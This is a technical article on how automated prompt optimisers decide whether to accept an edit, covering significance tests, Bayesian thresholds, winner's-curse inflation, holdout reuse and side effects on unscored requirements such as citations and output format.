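The chance that the edit is useless depends on how often such edits help as well as on $p$, so a $p$ of 0.21 doesn't mean that chance is 21%. If nine in ten of an optimiser's rewrites do harm, a four-ticket lead is more likely to be luck than if most of its rewrites are improvements.

Hu and Tang use this information to set the threshold. They assume that the true effects of proposed edits follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. If the measured gain is $\hat\Delta$ and its standard error is $e$, the best estimate of the true gain is a weighted average of the measured gain and the mean of past edits:

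$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid\hat\Delta]=\frac{s^2\,\hat\Delta+e^2\,\mu}{s^2+e^2}$$

The more precise the measurement, the more weight it gets. The Bayesian rule accepts the edit if this estimate is positive, which happens when

$$\hat\Delta>-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

The greedy rule's threshold of zero is right only if the average effect of an edit, $\mu$, is zero. When most edits are harmful, $\mu$ is negative and the threshold should be above zero.

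In Hu and Tang's pilot runs on TREC, with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, the first rewrites of a one-sentence prompt gained 5.6 points on average (standard deviation 8.6), while later rewrites lost 9.4 (standard deviation 7.1). If the support assistant's edits behaved like this, the threshold for later rewrites would be about 2.6 points at a standard error of 3.7 points, and the four-point gain would pass. With only 16 tickets and the same rate of disagreement, the threshold would rise to about 16 points. For the first rewrite, the formula gives a threshold slightly below zero, which would let through a small measured loss, so Hu and Tang also require a positive measured gain.

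They use a longer version of the formula when an optimiser compares several candidates with the same current version. If the current version happens to do badly on the selection set, every candidate's gain looks larger than it is, and the longer version allows for this shared error.

To compare the rules, Hu and Tang simulated single decisions, each with freshly drawn selection tasks. The table gives the average effect of one decision on held-out accuracy, in points:

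| Rule | 16 selection tasks | 128 selection tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| Exact test at the 5% level | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Bayesian threshold from a pilot | +0.28 | +0.66 |
| Best possible choice | +1.40 | +1.61 |

The Bayesian row leaves out one of the seven settings, which had no pilot. On the settings they shared, the Bayesian rule beat the greedy rule by 0.77 points per decision with 16 tasks and by 0.08 with 128. PACE had almost no effect with 16 tasks because it needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare in such a small set.

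The Bayesian rule did better mainly by accepting fewer edits. With a selection set of 16 tasks, it accepted an edit in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. Still, 59% of the edits it accepted were harmful, because no threshold can make up for how little information 16 tasks provide.

The rule also depends on good estimates of $\mu$ and $s$, which require a pilot run with a large evaluation set. When Hu and Tang took the estimates from a different task, the rule did no better than the exact test. When they had the optimiser estimate them from its own history, one set of three runs finished 6.2 points below the greedy rule. The rule's advantage on single decisions also didn't carry over to whole runs that reused a selection set, where none of the rules they tested reliably beat greedy acceptance.

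### What strict tests cost

A strict test blocks many useful edits along with those that scored well by chance. Liu and Long (2026) measured this in *Masked Erosion* with batches of 40 tasks. The exact test at the 5% level accepted an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions, while the greedy rule accepted it in 96%. On 40 tasks, a gain of 7.5 points is three tasks, and three wins without a loss give a $p$ of 0.125, so the test would reject the edit even if the measurement were perfect.

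With the level raised to 20%, the test accepted the same edit in 54% of decisions, but it also accepted 17% of edits that deleted a redundant safety instruction, compared with about 5% at the stricter level. ZayxShawn advises against PACE's default settings when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would be worse than accepting a bad edit.

Some optimisers use a looser rule for this reason. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) compares each candidate with the current version on a fresh batch of tasks and adjusts the difference between wins and losses for the number of tasks on which the two versions' results differ. Its threshold is deliberately less strict than a 5% significance test and is meant only to screen out weak candidates.

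Another way to avoid rejecting real improvements is to do more runs when the result is close. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) first runs every candidate on the same small group of tasks. It then gives extra tasks to the candidate with the largest lead, and to the rival with the best chance of overtaking it if that rival could still plausibly exceed the required margin. When the budget runs out or the result is clear, the leader replaces the current prompt if its wins minus its losses, per task, exceed that margin. This rule has no significance test, so it doesn't limit the rate of false acceptances, but it avoids wasting runs on candidates that are far behind.

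A strict acceptance rule becomes harder to meet as a program improves. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a change is safe to adopt if its gain on failed tasks is larger than its possible loss on solved tasks plus the error in measuring both. Suppose an assistant solves 70% of tickets, and an edit might lower success on those tickets by two percentage points. That loss would lower the overall score by 1.4 points, so to meet the condition, the edit's gain on previously failed tickets must raise the overall score by more than 1.4 points plus the measurement error.

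As fewer failures remain, fewer edits can gain that much. Cai and colleagues show that their first gate has a ceiling, above which it can't confirm further improvement. The ceiling rises if the gate estimates each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest loss the rule allows, but the remaining gains still get smaller and take more runs to confirm. If the support assistant reached 95% and a new edit gained one point while changing the result on 3% of tickets, the company would need about 1,850 tickets for an 80% chance of accepting the edit.

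## Why do measured gains shrink on new tasks?

An exact test evaluates one candidate at a time, but optimisers usually score several, keep the best and repeat the process on the same tasks. This inflates the measured gain in two ways. The best of several scores is usually ahead partly because of luck, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. Revisions based on earlier scores also come to fit the particular tasks in the selection set, which is *overfitting by reuse*.

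### The luckiest of ten candidates

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) borrows an example from a cartoon, in which researchers test so many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne that one eventually seems linked. The same can happen with prompts. Suppose an engineer writes ten new prompts for the support assistant, and none makes any real difference. As before, each one changes the result on about 14 of the 100 tickets, so the standard error of its measured gain is 3.7 points. Some of the ten will outscore the current prompt, and the engineer will look at the top one.

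Hu and Tang write the measured gain of candidate $k$ as

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the true gain, $c$ is the error that all the candidates share because they face the same current prompt, and $\eta_k$ is the candidate's own error. The shared error averages out to zero on fresh tickets and doesn't affect which candidate comes first, so the winner's lead comes from its own error. For worthless candidates, the average measured gain of the best one is

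$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k\hat\Delta_k\big]=\kappa_K\,e_\eta$$

where $e_\eta$ is the standard deviation of a candidate's own error and $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

If half of the error variance is shared, $e_\eta$ is $3.7/\sqrt2\approx2.6$ points. The best of ten prompts with no real gain has an average apparent gain of $1.54\times2.6\approx4$ points, the same as that of the candidate that solved 74 tickets. The greedy rule would accept one of these ten prompts about 90% of the time. Half is realistic, since the candidates' own errors made up 44% to 60% of the variance in Hu and Tang's experiments.

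When the candidates really differ, part of the winner's measured gain is real. If the true gains average zero with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the winner's measured gain is about 5.8 points on average. The top candidate is still the best choice, but the company should expect about half of that measured gain to be real.

A gate can create the same bias with only one candidate, because it lets through lucky results and blocks unlucky ones. If an edit truly loses 3.7 points and the standard error is also 3.7, it passes the greedy rule about 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages 2 points.

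### Fitting the same tasks again and again

The calculation for ten prompts assumes that the engineer wrote them all before testing any. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a set of tasks gives an unbiased estimate for a program that doesn't depend on it, but the next version does depend on it once earlier scores influence how that version is written.

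For example, an engineer testing a prompt on 100 tickets might keep a rule about gift cards because it raised the score by two tickets, then add a rule about split deliveries that builds on it, and continue for thirty rounds. Each rule looks sensible, and none mentions a particular ticket. But the engineer kept these rules because they suited those 100 tickets, and dropped others that would have suited next month's tickets.

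Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, measure how much information about the selection tasks ends up in the prompt. Picking one of $M$ fixed prompts contributes at most $\ln M$ units, and information from successive rounds adds up. If the total is $I$ and there are $k$ selection tasks, the final prompt's measured score can exceed its true score by at most $\sqrt{I/2k}$ on average.

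For 100 prompts written in advance and tested on 100 tickets, the limit is 15 points. For ten rounds of ten prompts, with each round depending on the previous winners, it is 34 points, even if the optimiser receives only the winners and no scores. These are worst cases, and most searches will stay far below them. Li and Long prove that some searches get close, so nobody can tighten the limit much without assuming something about the optimiser.

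### An experiment with 600 audit tasks

Hu and Tang measured the combined effect in loops that improve a single instruction, starting from one sentence such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model receives the current instruction and four of its failures, and writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a selection set that stays the same for the whole run, and an acceptance rule keeps one or none. Another 600 tasks form the audit set. The tasks are to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

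In exploratory runs, every candidate was scored on the audit set. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection tasks, the winner's real lead over the other candidates was 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

They then committed to five hypotheses in writing before starting 336 more runs with new audit tasks. The failures shown to the model now came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation. The main comparisons used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and eight runs per setting.

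| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| With greedy acceptance, 256 selection tasks lead to a larger real gain than 16 | Confirmed on TREC, where the gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger. No clear difference on GSM8K |
| A larger selection set brings the final score closer to the audit score | Confirmed in three of four settings. On Banking77, the result fell just short of significance |
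| Greedy acceptance with 16 tasks makes the Banking77 instruction worse | Not confirmed. The average loss was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7 |
| With 16 tasks, a Bayesian threshold set from pilot runs beats greedy acceptance | Not confirmed. It finished 2.1 points lower on average ($p=0.06$), and 5.7 points lower on GSM8K |
| With 16 tasks, choosing on one half and confirming on the other beats greedy acceptance | Not confirmed. It finished 1.6 points lower on average, and 6.4 points lower with the larger model on TREC |

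The clearest result is that the gap between the two scores was smaller with more selection tasks. The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the audit set with 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the run while audit accuracy fell slightly.

Companies with mature products rarely start from a one-sentence prompt, so a follow-up experiment by Hu and Tang is more relevant to them. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, an instruction that already worked well. With 16 selection tasks, the apparent gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 tasks, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These figures are averages over eight runs. Hu and Tang added four of the runs after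 seeing the results of the others, so the exact figures deserve less weight than those of the preregistered runs.

### The same gap in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also ran two published optimisers with their audit set. The table gives average gains over five runs, in points. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 task runs, and MIPROv2 had 24 trials.

| Optimiser | Tasks | Selection tasks | Gain on selection set | Gain on audit set |
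|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA | TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

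These figures describe the scores a user sees while the optimiser is running. They are no reason to doubt GEPA's published gains, which Agrawal and colleagues measured on separate test tasks.

GEPA's real gain hardly depended on the size of the selection set, although its apparent gain did. Scoring a candidate takes fewer evaluations on a small set, so GEPA could try about 40 rewrites per run with 16 tasks, compared with 3 to 5 with 256. The extra rewrites made up for the less accurate scores. MIPROv2 chose from the same 16 draft instructions with either set, so the larger set only helped it choose better. On TREC, the larger set doubled MIPROv2's real gain but required 16 times as many evaluations.

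More searching also makes the apparent gain less reliable. With 2,250 task runs and 16 selection tasks, GEPA's apparent gain on TREC was 45.0 points, but its real gain was 18.5.

### How a lucky incumbent blocks later candidates

Suppose the company adopts the luckiest of the ten worthless prompts. It scores 74 on the selection set, but its true rate is 70%. The next candidate has a true rate of 72%, so on average it will score 72 on the same tickets and lose to a worse prompt. It can win only if it is lucky too, or if it is a light rewrite of the incumbent and shares its luck. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*.

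Lock-in acts like a higher acceptance threshold, which blocks harmful edits as well as useful ones. The runs show the pattern lock-in would produce. With 16 selection tasks, edits accepted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 predicted by the winner's-curse model. Edits accepted against an earlier winner overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, compared with the model's prediction of 9.7 for fresh tasks. These errors still accumulated, and the current instruction's score was inflated by 13.6 points in the second half of the runs.

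It's less clear that lock-in does much harm. In the exploratory runs, the share of rewrites that outscored the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. On the audit set, the share fell only from 50% to 16%. Nearly all of those late audit-set gains were smaller than 1.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change with 600 audit tasks, so the higher share on the audit set doesn't show that the loop missed many improvements.

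Drawing a fresh selection set every round would prevent lock-in, and Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 tasks. The loop accepted twice as many edits as when it reused its tasks, and a larger share of them were harmful. The final real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 with reused tasks. This is weak evidence, since there were only three runs of each kind, but it fits the explanation that when most rewrites are harmful, an incumbent whose score is high by chance blocks some of them.

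### Do stricter gates help over a whole run?

The experiments with SAGE and PACE favoured stricter gates, while Hu and Tang found no benefit over whole runs. A fixed exact test at the 5% level did especially badly on TREC. With 16 selection tasks, it finished 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger. The studies differ in almost every respect:

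| | *SAGE* | ZayxShawn (PACE) | Hu and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Skill documents for agents | One prompt | One instruction |
| Tasks | Advanced mathematics, spreadsheets, search questions, office documents, household simulations | School mathematics, multiple-choice science | Sorting questions and messages, school mathematics |
| Models | Four recent open models, including DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | Mainly Qwen2.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters |
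| Selection tasks | Not reported | 40 in the main runs | 16 or 64 |
| Strictness of the gate | Tuned on held-out data | Fixed at 5% in the main runs | Fixed at 5%, or set from pilot runs |
| Runs per setting | Not reported | 3 to 5 | 8 |
| Main outcome | Solved tasks broken, and final score | Accepted edits without a real gain | Final accuracy on 600 audit tasks |

The results agree on the outcome that ZayxShawn emphasises. In Hu and Tang's TREC runs with 16 tasks, the exact test accepted three edits in 16 runs, none of them harmful. Greedy acceptance took 41 edits, seven of them harmful. The exact test therefore filtered out bad edits, but it also missed most of the available improvement.

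How much a strict test gives up depends on the size of the real gains. ZayxShawn's controlled runs contained one defect, and removing it gained at least 57 points in the main comparison, which 40 tasks are plenty to detect. On TREC, the instruction improved in smaller steps, and the first rewrite gained about 5 points on average in the pilot runs. An exact test on 16 tasks needs at least five wins to accept an edit, an apparent gain of 31 points. With 64 tasks, the test's shortfall against greedy acceptance narrowed to 3.9 and 6.2 points. On Banking77, where few rewrites helped, the test accepted no edits with 16 tasks and lost nothing by it.

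ZayxShawn also found that greedy acceptance can damage a program when no real improvement is available. Hu and Tang's exploratory runs on Banking77 seemed to confirm this, with an average loss of 5.4 points over three runs. The loss almost disappeared in their eight preregistered runs, so greedy acceptance does not reliably cause this damage.

The results in *SAGE* are harder to reconcile, though tuning may explain part of the difference. In Hu and Tang's pilot data, the best significance level was between 20% and 50% on TREC but 1% on Banking77, so a gate tuned to its tasks has an advantage over one fixed at 5%. Tuning can't explain the whole difference, because their Bayesian gate also used pilot data and still didn't beat greedy acceptance.

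The kind of task may matter more. On the mathematics and office benchmarks in *SAGE*, edits accepted by the greedy rule broke 28% to 46% of the tasks the agent had already solved. The new gate raised final scores there by 15.4 and 12.8 points on average, compared with 2.6 to 6.8 points on the other three. Hu and Tang didn't test agents or a gate that puts extra weight on losses, and they ran PACE's published betting rule only on single decisions.

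A strict test is a sound choice when a bad edit is harmful in itself, as it would be for an assistant that issues refunds. A fixed 5% test on a few dozen tasks is a poor way to find the best final program if the real gains are modest. Stricter gates look promising for agents whose edits often break tasks they had already solved, but the evidence comes from one paper without repeated runs.

### Bigger sets and separate audits

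A larger selection set reduces both causes of shrinkage, but slowly. The apparent gain from luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it from 4 points to 2 for the ten worthless prompts would take 400 tickets.

An audit set can require fewer task runs than the search, because the company runs only two versions on it. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 audit tasks near the end of each search. This took 128 extra task runs, a tenth of the number the search used with 16 selection tasks. The typical error of the reported gain (the root-mean-square error) fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, and the average bias fell from 10.8 points to zero.

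An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. An audit removes the bias but not the noise. With 128 audit tasks, the error was 4.4 points. For the support assistant, 400 audit tickets would give a standard error of 1.9 points if the prompts disagreed at the same rate.

A loop can also correct its figures without extra tasks by shrinking each winner's lead according to how noisy the scores are. In the same runs, this removed nearly all of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The estimates were too high in some settings and too low in others, because the correction can't detect an error that all the candidates share.

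The audit set stays unbiased only while it has no influence on the prompt. If the company dislikes the audit result and edits the prompt until the result improves, the audit set becomes a second selection set.

### Limiting what the optimiser learns

Fresh audit tickets are hard to obtain, so statisticians have looked for ways to reuse them. Dwork and colleagues designed a *reusable holdout*. Developers can study one set of tasks as much as they like, but they can query the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares the results on the two sets. If the results are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns a score with random noise added.

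Thresholdout keeps developers from fitting the holdout set by limiting what they learn about it. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the set, provided that the number of times it detects overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. Developers whose changes rarely overfit can therefore run many queries, but an optimiser that keeps fitting its feedback tickets would reach the limit on detections much sooner. On a set of 100 tickets, noise large enough to hide the contribution of a single ticket could easily hide a four-point gain too.

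The Ladder (Blum and Hardt, 2015) is a scoring method designed for competitions in which teams submit many programs and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If a new score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. For example, if the best score so far is 75 and the margin is 3 points, a candidate that solves 77 tickets is shown as 75, and one that solves 79 is shown as 78. The optimiser can't select for changes of one or two tickets because they don't affect the score it receives.

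The worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions on an ordinary leaderboard, but only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number on the Ladder. In a simulated attack, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder stayed close to the true scores. However, Blum and Hardt found no significant difference between the two on submissions from a real competition on the platform Kaggle, where there had been little overfitting.

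The Ladder's guarantee requires far more tasks than most prompt developers have. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number required grows with the inverse cube of the error allowed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the error within 5 points takes about 8,000 tasks. The requirement also grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so four engineers who each run a search on the same tickets would need four times as many.

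Limiting the information an optimiser gets from the selection set still helps when the set is small, because it limits how closely the optimiser can fit that set. GEPA instead uses scores on individual selection tasks to choose which prompt to edit next, which gives it more information to fit.

### An interval for the whole procedure

Even a fair audit score has an uncertainty that depends on how the company chose the winner. SIREN, from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, calculates an interval that allows for the choice:

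1. When the search ends, freeze a shortlist of candidates and take a pool of tasks that the search never used.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Use the scoring part to give each candidate a weight, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Average the candidates' held-out scores using those weights.
5. Repeat with other splits and average the results.
6. Reweight the tasks at random many times to see how much the result depends on which tasks were in the pool.

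The last step includes each task's effect on both the weights and the final scores, so the interval also covers uncertainty about the choice. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open models on a set of multiple-choice questions and found that reporting the winning prompt's own score could overstate its performance and change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

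The interval is valid when the pool is large, the shortlist is fixed, and the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking only the top candidate, as most companies do, violates the last condition. With the default setting, a prompt that scores 0.74 gets only about 4% more weight than one that scores 0.70, so the result is close to a plain average over the shortlist. This result may be well below the performance of the prompt that the company ships.

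### Splitting by topic

A random split can put near-copies of a task in more than one set. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) therefore split their tasks by topic in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, so that no topic appeared in more than one set. They used GEPA to revise the two prompts of an agent that searches a collection of articles and writes a report with citations. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and depended on whether the answer was right and whether the cited pages supported it. Language models did much of the grading. The optimiser had 24 training tasks and 24 selection tasks, and the audit set had 500 tasks on 254 topics.

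In the main run, the score rose by 0.202 on the selection set but by only 0.079 on the audit set (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two further runs had audit gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The gap between the selection and audit gains varied much more than the audit gains did, from 0.034 to 0.160.

Memorisation does not seem to explain why the winning prompts produced smaller gains on new topics, even though nearly half of their text was a list of training questions with answers. When Lumer and colleagues tested the prompts on the 24 training questions, the gain was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. On fresh questions about the training topics, the gain was smaller for topics with memorised answers (0.071) than for the others (0.154), although each group had only 48 questions.

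They conclude that the gap came from choosing the best candidate on a small set with a noisy grader. The design supports this conclusion because the selection questions shared no topics with the training questions, so memorised training answers could hardly have raised the selection score. On 24 tasks, the standard error of a gain would be about 0.065, so picking the best of six revisions could add roughly 0.06 to 0.08 through luck alone, which could plausibly explain the size of the gap.

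Reading a prompt for copied answers therefore cannot replace measuring it on new tasks. Here, the copied answers were easy to see but did not raise the score. Luck inflated it, which could not be detected by reading the text.

Tasks with different identifiers can still have the same text, so a split by identifier needs checking for duplicates. Hu and Tang separated their audit tasks this way and later found 12 TREC questions whose exact text also appeared among the remaining tasks. Removing these questions hardly changed the results.

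Splitting by topic isn't always the right choice, because it measures how well a prompt will do on new subjects. Most of the support assistant's tickets next month will concern the same refunds and return dates as this month's, so it makes more sense to keep all the tickets from one incident in the same set and to use the most recent month as the audit set.

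## What can a change break that the metric does not measure?

An audit set shows whether a gain carries over to new tasks, but it normally uses the same metric as the selection set. Suppose a new prompt for the support assistant raises the share of solved tickets by 4 points on the audit set, and the gain is real. The prompt also tells the assistant to link to the policy behind each answer, but only 45% of replies now have the link, down from 90% with the old version. The metric checks refunds, dates and closed accounts, so the missing links don't affect the score, however many audit tickets the company adds.

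A *false gain* exists only in the measurement, because the candidate was lucky or fitted the selection tasks. The gain in this example is real but has a *hidden cost*. To weigh the two, let $r_j(c)$ be the share of replies that meet requirement $j$, and let $w_j$ be the importance of that requirement relative to solving a ticket. The value of a version is then

$$V(c)=s(c)+\sum_j w_j\,r_j(c)$$

A gain in $s$ comes with a hidden loss if some $r_j$ falls. If the company values a link at a tenth of a solved ticket, the new prompt gains 4 points and loses 4.5, so the old prompt was slightly better.

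### Goodhart's law when the metric is incomplete

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, lists four mechanisms behind this. In the simplest, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing the highest score also selects for error. Bayesian corrections like Hu and Tang's can reduce the resulting false gains. They don't help when a change breaks a requirement that the metric doesn't measure, because that requirement was never in the data.

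*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an incomplete metric. A designer cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives an optimiser an objective that contains only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the objective and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

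Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. A balanced system has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, full optimisation brings those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the total rose at first and then fell.

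When a reply has a maximum length, adding words to one part leaves fewer for the rest. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), which used automatic checks for 60 requirements across three tasks, also found that putting every requirement into a single prompt lowered performance, because models have trouble following long, complex instructions. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but they did so inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse after a model update, so a company can lose a quality that nobody wrote down.

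Still, the theorem applies to an optimiser that runs to completion, while a prompt optimiser may test only a few dozen versions. Some requirements, such as including a link to a policy, are also very easy to keep meeting. The theorem gives a reason to expect losses that the metric doesn't measure, but it doesn't show how large they are in practice.

### Three optimisers and four unscored requirements

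*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured these side effects for GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on three tasks. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers combine facts from several supplied paragraphs, SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the supplied passage does not answer, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

For the question sets, the initial prompt stated these requirements:

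| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Format: reply with a single JSON object (structured data that other programs can read) and nothing else | The whole reply is a JSON object with the right fields |
| Citations, on HotpotQA only: list the paragraphs that support the answer | Every cited title appears in the supplied text, with at least one citation if the question has an answer |
| Abstention: answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain enough information | The reply does so on questions without an answer |
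| Length: keep the answer to 20 words | The answer has at most 20 words |

The optimisers could rewrite the whole prompt but received only the task score. For the question sets, this score was exact match, the share of answers identical to the stored answer. Each optimiser ran three times per task, with up to 500 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 per run. Replies to the questions could be at most 200 tokens long.

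Han and Kim then compared the initial and optimised prompts on the same test questions. They counted a new violation when only the optimised prompt broke a requirement, and a repair when only the initial prompt did. The *net regression* on a requirement is the number of new violations minus repairs, as a share of all tasks.

They also ran the initial prompt twice to see how many violations would appear without any edit. This *noise floor* was at most 0.7% for every requirement. Before the main runs, they committed to their hypotheses and tests in a tagged version of their own repository.

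On HotpotQA, exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, but citations had a net regression of 10.7 to 41.6 points. Abstention and answer length also got worse. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35% to between 72% and 78% without such damage, and abstention improved slightly. The average IFEval score changed by less than one point.

Every optimiser met the preregistered criterion for causing regressions. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the optimisers had traded citations for accuracy, much as the theorem predicts.

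### Most of the broken citations were cut-off replies

Han and Kim noticed that violations of the citation, abstention and length rules rose and fell together across HotpotQA runs, which suggested a single cause. The optimised prompts made the model write out its reasoning before the JSON object, so many replies reached the 200-token limit before the object appeared. Under a rule fixed before the experiment, a reply without a readable object counted as breaking every content requirement that applied, so one cut-off reply could add three violations.

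Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 (98.4%) came from replies like this. Han and Kim then raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and ran the same prompts again:

| Result on HotpotQA | Token limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Replies without a readable object | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
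| Replies without a readable object | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression on citations | 200 | – | 22.3 points | 41.6 points | 10.7 points |
| Net regression on citations | 1,024 | – | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |

(One of Han and Kim's tables prints TextGrad's exact match at the lower limit as 0.017. Two others have 0.517, the only one of the two values that fits the reported gains.)

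With the higher token limit, citations were slightly better than under the initial prompt, and the net regressions on abstention and length were at most half a point. MIPROv2 went from the lowest score of the three to the highest. The rerun was not preregistered, but it is convincing because it changed only the token limit and covered all 450 test questions. Han and Kim had also found little damage when they compared only the questions on which both prompts gave a readable object, but that evidence is weaker because the comparison probably leaves out the questions that needed the most reasoning.

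The output format was still broken at the higher limit, where 26% to 62% of replies under the optimised prompts began with reasoning, compared with 2.7% under the initial prompt. The initial prompt also failed the strict format check on about 90% of questions, mostly because its replies put code-block markers around the object. A program can easily strip those markers. It can also skip the reasoning if its developer planned for that, but a strict program will reject the reply. The optimised prompts still improved the format by the preregistered count, because they broke the rule less often than the initial prompt.

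The score did not reflect this problem because Han and Kim's scoring code extracted the first JSON object in a reply. Reasoning before the object therefore did not lower the score unless it used up the available tokens. It did make replies longer, raising the 90th-percentile length from 85 tokens to between 235 and 355.

Reading the optimised prompts would probably not have revealed the problem. In 61 of 63 cases, the requirement's key phrase was still in the prompt, although a phrase search can't detect a contradictory instruction elsewhere. The model wrote out its reasoning even though the prompt still told it to return only JSON.

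These results are good evidence that the token limit caused the apparent loss of citations, but much weaker evidence that optimisation generally leaves unscored requirements intact. Han and Kim used one task model and tried at most ten prompts per search, and they estimate that the study could have missed net regressions smaller than about 15 points.

### Why two simple gates failed

Han and Kim also tested two gates that accounted for the extra requirements. A gate succeeded if it removed at least half of the new violations and lowered the task score by no more than one point. Neither succeeded on the question sets.

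The *selection gate* checked the three best candidates from each finished search and rejected any with a net regression on an unscored requirement. If none passed, it returned the initial prompt. This happened in all nine HotpotQA runs, so the entire accuracy gain was lost. On SQuAD 2.0, the gate kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match fell from 72–78% to 50–61%.

On HotpotQA, the gate was partly right, because many of the optimised prompts' replies contained no answer within the 200-token limit. The remedy was to raise the limit, which a gate that can only accept or reject prompts can't do.

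The zero-regression rule was also too strict for noisy data. In three HotpotQA runs, the initial prompt failed its own test when Han and Kim entered it as a candidate, because the results on one or two questions had changed. The problem gets worse with more requirements. Suppose the company checks the support assistant's four requirements on 400 tickets, and on each requirement run-to-run variation breaks 1% of replies and repairs another 1%. If the requirements vary independently, a harmless edit has only about an 11% chance of showing no net regression on any of them.

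During the search, the *in-loop gate* gave a score of zero to any reply that broke a requirement and sent the optimiser a description of the violation. With GEPA on HotpotQA, the share of replies in strictly correct format rose from 19% to 74%, but exact match was 6 points lower than without the gate. With TextGrad, exact match was 14 points lower. New violations fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement, and most of these reductions were smaller than the required 50%.

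MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its gated runs on the question sets. That prompt scored nearly zero under this gate because the model put code-block markers around most of its answers. A correct answer inside those markers scored the same as an invented citation, so the score gave little information about which prompts were better. Han and Kim didn't determine why MIPROv2 never adopted another candidate.

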